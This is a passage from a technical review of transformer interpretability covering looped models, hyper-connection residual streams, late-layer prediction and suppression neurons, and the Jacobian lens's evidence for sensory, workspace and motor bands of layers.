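In most of the models, the familiar pattern of stages repeated within every pass instead of spanning the whole computation. One pass through Ouro resembled the full depth of an ordinary Llama model, although its developers had trained it with loops from the start. In the converted Llama, the separate first and last layers kept the initial and final stages, while the looped block repeated the middle ones. Huginn was the exception. Blayney and colleagues knew of no ordinary model with a similar pattern, and they attribute the difference to Huginn's repeated normalization of the stream.

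Some improvement does build up across passes. In Huginn, the accuracy of probes for the answers to science questions rose substantially over about the first ten passes, then levelled off. A layer can therefore keep the same kind of role in each pass while working on a better representation.

Blayney and colleagues also report repeated "detokenization" in Ouro. Early in each later pass, the logit lens became worse at reading the answer, then improved again towards the end. They interpret this as the early layers moving the representation out of the form used to predict tokens. Joining the pieces of a split word is a different process, and the mixing score can't detect it either, because a head at "arian" scores 0 whether it attends only to "Libert" or only to "arian" itself. Researchers could repeat Busigin and Pinter's patching experiments on each pass to find out whether Ouro joins words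 once or every time.

#### What carries over between passes

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, examined what information a looped model keeps from one pass through its layers to the next. They treated each use of a layer as a separate step and fitted the Jacobian lens to the full sequence of steps. One of their prompts was "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", which requires the model to identify Italy without naming it. In an ordinary 64-layer Qwen model, the lens could carry the concept across 39 layers. In the looped model Ouro, it worked within a pass but failed between the second pass and the third, even though both contained "Italy". Wang and Reid conclude that Ouro rebuilds such content in every pass.

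Ouro may repeat its stages because its training rewards it for predicting the next token at the end of every pass. Each pass therefore has to convert its content into token scores, and the next pass has to convert it back. Training rewarded Huginn only for its final output, and the same kind of content stayed available across all 16 of its passes. When Wang and Reid interfered with the input that Huginn feeds back into its core, they found that the model was continually recomputing this content from that input rather than just storing it.

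*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) compared two ways of reading Huginn's hidden states, the logit lens and a lens that first applies the model's final layers. The results varied sharply with the lens and with the layer inside the core, and they did not approach an answer smoothly as they do in ordinary models.

#### When the stages drift

A layer can repeat the same stage only if it receives similar input each time. Blayney and colleagues found that Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama mostly settled into a cycle, in which each layer's output was nearly the same on every pass. Ouro did not, and when they ran it for more passes than in training, its stages drifted.

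They tested the role of stability by training small Parcae models in which a single number $\rho$ controlled how much of the old stream survived each pass:

$$x_{t+1}=\rho\,x_t + \text{(repeated input)} + \text{(new computation)}.$$

Leaving aside what the layers write back, only 0.4% of the original stream remains after four passes at $\rho=0.25$, while all of it remains at $\rho=1$, as in an ordinary residual stream. The model with $\rho=0.25$ kept its stages for up to 128 passes, although it was trained with at most 16. With $\rho=1$, the stream kept growing, predictions worsened beyond the training range and the stages drifted. This is good evidence that a layer's role depends on the state it receives as well as on its weights.

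### Several residual streams

Other designs keep the layers separate and change the stream instead. Hyper-connections give each token several parallel residual streams, usually four. The model starts with identical copies of the embedding and learns how each layer should read from, write to and mix the streams. If the rows of $X_l$ are the streams before step $l$, the update is

$$X_{l+1}=M_lX_l+q_l\,F_l(p_lX_l).$$

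$F_l$ is an ordinary attention or MLP step, which still receives and returns a single vector. The row $p_l$ sets how much the step reads from each stream, the column $q_l$ sets how much it writes to each, and the matrix $M_l$ mixes the streams.

#### What remains of the path expansion

Substituting one update into the next again gives a sum. What an early step $l$ contributes to the input of a later step $m$ is

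$$\underbrace{\big(p_m\,M_{m-1}\cdots M_{l+1}\,q_l\big)}_{\text{one number}}\;F_l(p_lX_l).$$

The bracket is a single number because the mixing acts between streams and does not mix the coordinates within each stream. Ignoring normalization, the virtual weights $W_{out}W_{in}$ between two MLPs are therefore only multiplied by this number.

However, the steps in between now affect the direct connection, which they could not do in an ordinary stream. Suppose there are two streams, and each mixing step keeps 90% of a stream and takes 10% from the other. An early MLP writes only to the first stream. After one mixing step, a later MLP that reads only the first stream receives 0.9 of the early MLP's output, and one that reads only the second receives 0.1. After ten mixing steps, they receive about 0.55 and 0.45, so it hardly matters which stream the later MLP reads.

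The model also computes $p$, $q$ and $M$ from the streams, so they can differ from token to token. Like attention patterns, they must be held fixed for the output to be a sum of paths. *Ablate and Rescue* does this when it deletes streams from a running model. Where a head attends can still be separated from what it copies, but the weights alone no longer determine how strongly two components are connected.

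#### DeepSeek's constraint

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, found that a long product of unrestricted mixing matrices could amplify a signal about 3,000 times in a 27-billion-parameter model at DeepSeek. They therefore required every mixing matrix to have no negative entries, with each row and each column summing to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and the product of several such matrices has the same properties. In practice, the largest amplification fell to about 1.6 times. The constrained model scored 51.0 on the BBH reasoning tests, compared with 43.8 for a model with one stream.

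*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two large released models that use this design in their first few layers, where a fixed function of each token's identity chooses the experts that process it. This shows that token identity is a good enough basis for dividing up early MLP work in a strong model. It doesn't make that work purely lexical, because the chosen experts read a vector that attention has already changed.

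#### How trained models use the streams

A model with four streams can behave much like a model with one. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found that one stream soon dominated reading and writing in small language models. When they trained models with most of the mixing switched off, performance changed little on most of the test texts.

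*Ablate and Rescue* found more sharing in a model with 781 million parameters. The researchers deleted two streams at a layer and then restored one. On average, restoring one stream undid 58% to 84% of the change in the predictions, depending on the pair. Streams with similar representations were not always equally useful, so similarity alone does not reliably show whether one stream can replace another.

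Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* They found that a typical step used about two of the four streams, and that which streams dominated changed with depth. Mixing was concentrated in the first half of the 43 layers. Replacing the mixing matrices there with ones that kept the streams separate raised perplexity by 41%, compared with 1.9% for the same change in the second half.

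Those early matrices hardly needed to vary with the text, though. When Zhao and colleagues replaced each one with its average over many tokens, perplexity rose by just 0.2%. A path expansion could therefore treat the early mixing as fixed and still describe the model well. The 41% figure has the same limitation as the damage from deleting a first layer. Early mixing determines what every later layer receives, so we can't tell from that figure what kind of information the streams were exchanging.

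Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, adapted a search model that finds documents both by matching words and by comparing meanings. They trained some residual streams to match words and others to compare meanings. The two groups stayed similar through most of the network and separated only in the final layers, but the division still improved search results.

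So the early layers did not become specific to the word-matching task. But the training signals entered at the top of an already trained model, which makes late separation likely. The word-matching part also took each token's identity directly from the input and used its streams only to decide how important that token was. The late split is therefore evidence of where two search tasks begin to need different representations, not of where a language model stores or joins words.

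## What the late layers do

Disturbing the last layers of some models does about as much damage as disturbing the first. Partly for this reason, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* speculates that the second half of a model is in some sense the dual of the first. If early layers join tokens into words, late layers would break words back into tokens. The idea comes from the altered models in *Softmax Linear Units*.

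### "St", "rag", "glers"

In the last layer of one of those models, Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that fires on the token "st" and raises the score of "rag". They think it helps the model write "stragglers", which the tokenizer splits into "st", "rag" and "glers". Another output neuron fires on "n" and raises the score of "app", as in "nappies". They called this "re-tokenization" and compared each of these neurons to an extra entry in the output vocabulary that is available only when the preceding tokens fit.

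Neurons this close to the output are easy to read, because only normalization and the unembedding follow them. Apart from a scale factor, a neuron with activation $a$ and output weights $w_{out}$ changes the token scores by

$$a\,w_{out}W_U.$$

The product $w_{out}W_U$ has one number for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the neuron writes $(2, -1)$, and the unembedding vectors are $(1, -1)$ for "rag" and $(0, 1)$ for "and". Each unit of the neuron's activation then raises the logit for "rag" by 3 and lowers the logit for "and" by 1.

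Elhage and colleagues used this product to check their interpretations in a one-layer model. One neuron seemed to fire on base64, an encoding that turns data into random-looking letters and digits. Its weights raised the scores of random mixed-case strings and lowered those of common English words, as expected if the interpretation was right.

The "st" neuron's weights show that it favours "rag", but not why it fires. If it fired on every "st", it would only reflect the fact that "rag" sometimes comes next. For it to be retokenizing, it must fire because earlier layers have already represented "stragglers". Elhage and colleagues inferred this from the neuron's position near the output and the texts that activated it. They didn't change the model's internal representation of the word to see whether the neuron responded, or count how many late neurons work this way.

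### Neurons that raise scores and neurons that lower them

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied the same product to whole models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They first compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points and found that only 1–5% of neurons responded to the same inputs in every copy. Almost all of these shared neurons in the later layers had one of three simple effects on the scores.

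| Type of neuron | Effect | Example from GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | raises a small set of related tokens | numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years |
| Suppression | lowers a small set of related tokens | tokens containing an opening parenthesis |
| Partition | raises one large group and lowers the rest | raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't |

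The partition neuron in the table promotes tokens that begin with a space. In GPT-2's vocabulary a leading space usually marks the start of a word, so the neuron shifts the model's prediction towards starting a new word and away from continuing the current one, without favouring any particular word.

To count prediction and suppression neurons automatically, Gurnee and colleagues examined the distribution of each neuron's effects across the vocabulary. Both types change a few scores a lot and leave most unchanged, which gives high kurtosis. The skew, which measures whether the extreme values lie mostly above or below the average, is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. In all five copies of GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons became increasingly common after about the midpoint, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them at the very end. GPT-2 uses the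 same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which might have produced this pattern, so the researchers repeated the count in five Pythia models and found largely the same result.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* extended the counts to Microsoft's Phi models. Prediction neurons were densest about 85% of the way through the layers, and suppression neurons in the last few layers. The proportions varied widely between model families. In some Phi models, prediction neurons made up nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons 25%, several times the density in GPT-2 or Pythia.

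These counts depend on the unembedding, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that only the last layers have to store concepts along the directions it reads. The counts would miss a neuron a third of the way through the model that strongly favours some set of tokens through its effect on later layers. Part of the rise after the midpoint may therefore come from a change in the directions that layers use to store concepts. That wouldn't easily explain why suppression neurons come to outnumber prediction neurons in the last layers, because the same measurement identifies both.

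### Spelling words or adjusting confidence

Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that lower the scores of years fire far more often when the next token really is a year. They suggest that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain. Many prediction and suppression neurons would then each adjust the scores of the same tokens, and their separate errors would partly cancel. On this account, suppression neurons mostly keep the model from being overconfident, rather than helping it spell out words.

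Another neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium has unusually large weights but hardly changes the scores directly, because it writes mostly in directions that the unembedding maps close to zero. But a large addition in any direction increases the divisor in the final normalization, which shrinks everything else. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Halving the scores changes these to about 51%, 31% and 19%, which keeps the tokens in the same order but makes the prediction less confident.

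When Gurnee and colleagues fixed this neuron at higher values, the predictions did become less certain. A neuron one layer earlier writes in nearly the opposite direction and makes predictions more certain. The account is incomplete, because raising the first neuron's activity sometimes made predictions more certain too.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* comes closer to spelling in one experiment, which trained probes to tell whether a 24-token passage was followed by "ing", using 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons. Probes using groups of neurons did better than those using any single neuron, and some did better than the model's own top prediction. The comparison with the model favors the probes, because they answered a yes-or-no question while the model had to choose from its entire vocabulary.

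The result supports the idea of voting. It's weaker evidence for retokenization, because "ing" can follow "Trend" for two reasons. The model may already represent the word "Trending", or the grammar of the sentence may call for a participle.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Testing whether late layers turn concepts into tokens also requires knowing what the middle layers pass to them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers read the middle layers with the Jacobian lens.

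Let $x_t^\ell$ be the stream vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which small changes to this vector alter the final vector at the same position or a later position $t'$. The lens uses its average over positions and prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{L}}{\partial x_t^{\ell}}\right].$$

The lens then replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix:

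$$\text{lens}(x)=\text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(x\,J_\ell)\,W_U\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary logit lens. Suppose a middle layer stores "fruit" along $(1,0)$, but the unembedding looks for it along $(0,1)$, and later layers usually carry it from one direction to the other. The logit lens would miss it. The average Jacobian would be roughly

$$J_\ell=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

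which turns $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$, and "fruit" becomes readable.

The average also removes effects specific to one prompt, leaving a list of tokens that the vector tends to make the model produce, immediately or later. According to *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, most of the measured advantage over the logit lens comes from including later positions. For example, "basketball" is unlikely to come straight after "Michael Jordan" but may well appear later in the text.

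### Three bands

The researchers applied the lens mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found three bands of layers.

- *Up to about 38% of the depth*, the readings looked close to random and almost never matched the model's next token.
- *From about 38% to 92%*, they concentrated on a few tokens, often abstract ones. The same token tended to stay on top from one position to the next, as one would expect of a topic rather than a single word.
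- *In the last layers*, that persistence fell and the match with the next token rose steeply.

The paper calls these bands "sensory", "workspace" and "motor". The names refer to global workspace theory, which holds that information in the brain becomes conscious when it enters a hub that many other processes can read. The boundaries are probably less sharp than they look, because the researchers sampled only 25 layers, and in some models the change was more gradual. In a separate measurement, Wang and Reid placed the start of readable content at layers 20 to 23 of the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B, also about a third of the way up.

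In one example, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the lens showed "orange", "fruit" and "imagine" in the middle layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers.

The last layers supply "edly", the next piece of "crookedly", which looks like retokenization, but the model could also have copied it from the instructions, as an induction head would, without representing the whole word. The concept visible in the middle layers was fruit, which was unrelated to the output. The lens didn't show what the last layers turned into "edly".

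Late layers sometimes turn concepts that the lens can read into tokens, but most everyday predictions don't seem to depend on such concepts. The researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a range of layers. On ordinary text, most of the model's next-token predictions survived. On questions that require an unstated intermediate step, accuracy dropped, and at the strongest setting it fell to nearly zero. The content the lens can read never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the stream.

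Even the "abstract" readings are related to the model's output. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the lens mathematically to the best linear readout of the model's future output, so every word the lens shows is one the model might later output.

### The unreadable first third

The Anthropic researchers note that the first band may be unreadable because early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or because the lens fails to read what they do contain. They don't conclude that it is unreadable because the model is still putting words together there.

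There is evidence for the second possibility, that at least some of the early noise comes from the method. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* presents a modified lens that gives clearer early readings and finds relevant concepts that the original misses. The model's activations are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes from the change in how the Jacobian is calculated. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* explains that the modified version treats certain nonlinear quantities, such as the divisor in normalization, as constants when it calculates the rates of change.

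*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026) gives a reason to expect the lens to miss word-level processing in particular. The lens averages each direction's effect over many later positions. If a direction changes the output by +1 at each of the next four positions, the average is 1. If the changes are +1, −1, +1 and −1, the average is 0, although the effect at each position is just as large. The lens therefore picks up slowly changing information, such as a document's topic, more readily than information that changes from word to word.

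They tested this on small transformers trained on artificial sequences with several hidden variables. When the variables differed in how fast they changed, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in almost every run. In real language models, the directions it picked out were also steadier across positions than random ones. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that would pick up fast-changing information instead:

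$$J_\ell^{\,\omega}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1H\sum_{\tau=1}^{H}e^{-i\omega\tau}\,\frac{\partial x_{t+\tau}^{L}}{\partial x_t^{\ell}}\right].$$

Here $H$ is the number of later positions, and $\omega$ sets how fast a change the lens responds to. At $\omega=\pi$ the weights alternate in sign, so the second example above would give an average of size 1 and the first would give 0. This lens could test early layers better, but so far Ostrow and colleagues have shown its selectivity only in their artificial task. Their formula starts at the next position, while Anthropic's includes the current one, so the original lens may keep somewhat more local information than the theory implies.

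The looped model Ouro gives another reason for caution. Wang and Reid found early layers without readable content in every pass through its stack. Unless Ouro joins its words again in each pass, the unreadable layers in later passes must have some other cause.

The best evidence that something changes about a third of the way up comes from an Anthropic experiment that didn't use the lens. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, and replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers, the vector at that position shifted smoothly as they changed the proportions. From about 38% of the depth onward, it jumped from one country to the other at a threshold. Early layers thus seem to largely preserve the input, and later ones seem to resolve it into one interpretation. But each country was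 a single token, so the experiment doesn't test whether early layers combine tokens into words.

### A failure on GPT-2

An independent attempt to use the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium failed. The Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Fitting the Jacobian lens on more text made almost no difference.

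This may be the wrong test, which would explain part of the result. The lens isn't meant to show the next token before the last few layers, and it rarely does in Claude either. But the lens also did worse on GPT-2 at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, where it should have had an advantage.

The choice of model probably matters more. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves little to correct, whereas *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports that it fails entirely on BLOOM and OPT. The GPT-2 models tested were also tiny by current standards, with at most 355 million parameters. *JLence*, a reimplementation from scratch, reproduced the lens results on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and the review reproduced them on the larger Qwen 3.6 27B. A test on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, would help show whether size or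 model family is responsible.

A version of the lens that kept only its largest weights appeared to beat the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers, but this was because it returned commas, spaces and other common tokens almost regardless of the text. The same problem makes it hard to interpret the common words that other lenses return in early layers.

We can't yet assume that GPT-2 has the three bands. This matters because GPT-2 Small provided some of the most detailed evidence about early layers, including the heads that match word pieces and the neurons that respond to topics.

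### A mirror image or a different job

Late layers convert internal content into token scores, as the three-stage picture holds, but they don't reverse the early layers' work. Detokenization combines information from several positions into one vector. Reversing it would mean spreading one vector over several positions, which no transformer of this kind does. At each position, the late layers help choose a single token, which then becomes input for another pass through all the layers. Writing "stragglers" therefore takes three passes, and in the second, the early layers process "st" before any late neuron can raise the score of "rag".

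Much of the late layers' work also has no counterpart in the early layers. Late layers can lower the score of a plausible year or make every prediction less certain, and detokenization does nothing similar. Even when a word has its own token and doesn't need to be spelled out in pieces, the model still has to assign it a probability.

The late layers also don't have to restore the pieces that the early layers joined. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) split 500 single-token words in two, such as "air" + "port", and asked five models to remember each one. They built a vector for each concept from the models' activations a few words later and compared it with the Jacobian lens directions for all 500 intact words. The vector was closest to the correct word's direction 98.0–99.8% of the time, compared with at most 66.8% for vectors based on the pieces alone.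 After a model reads "air" and "port", its activations thus contain something very close to the direction for producing "airport" as one token.

Words and phrases without their own token are the harder case, because the model has to write them in pieces. Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated intermediate concept is "black hole". At layer 24 of 32, the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth. On 2,400 such prompts, the models completed the intended concept 89.9% of the time when given its first token and the original text. The vector may have contained the whole concept, or the models may have worked out "hole" from "black" and the clues.

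An experiment on multi-token output could distinguish these possibilities. A researcher would write two prompts whose clues lead to different words with the same first token, such as "stragglers" and another word starting with "st". To rule out copying, neither prompt would contain its word. After the model produces "st" in both runs, the researcher would copy a middle-layer vector from the "stragglers" run into the other run and block later heads from rereading the clues. If late layers spell from a representation of the whole word, the next token should change to "rag".

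The researcher could then switch off the late neurons that favour "rag" after "st", along with others like them. If these neurons retokenize, the model should start to misspell split words but do no worse on words that have their own tokens. If they mainly adjust confidence, the model should do worse on both kinds of word by about the same amount and seldom choose a different piece. Repeating the patch one position earlier, with a pair of words that begin with different tokens, would show whether the model already represented the whole word before it wrote the first piece.
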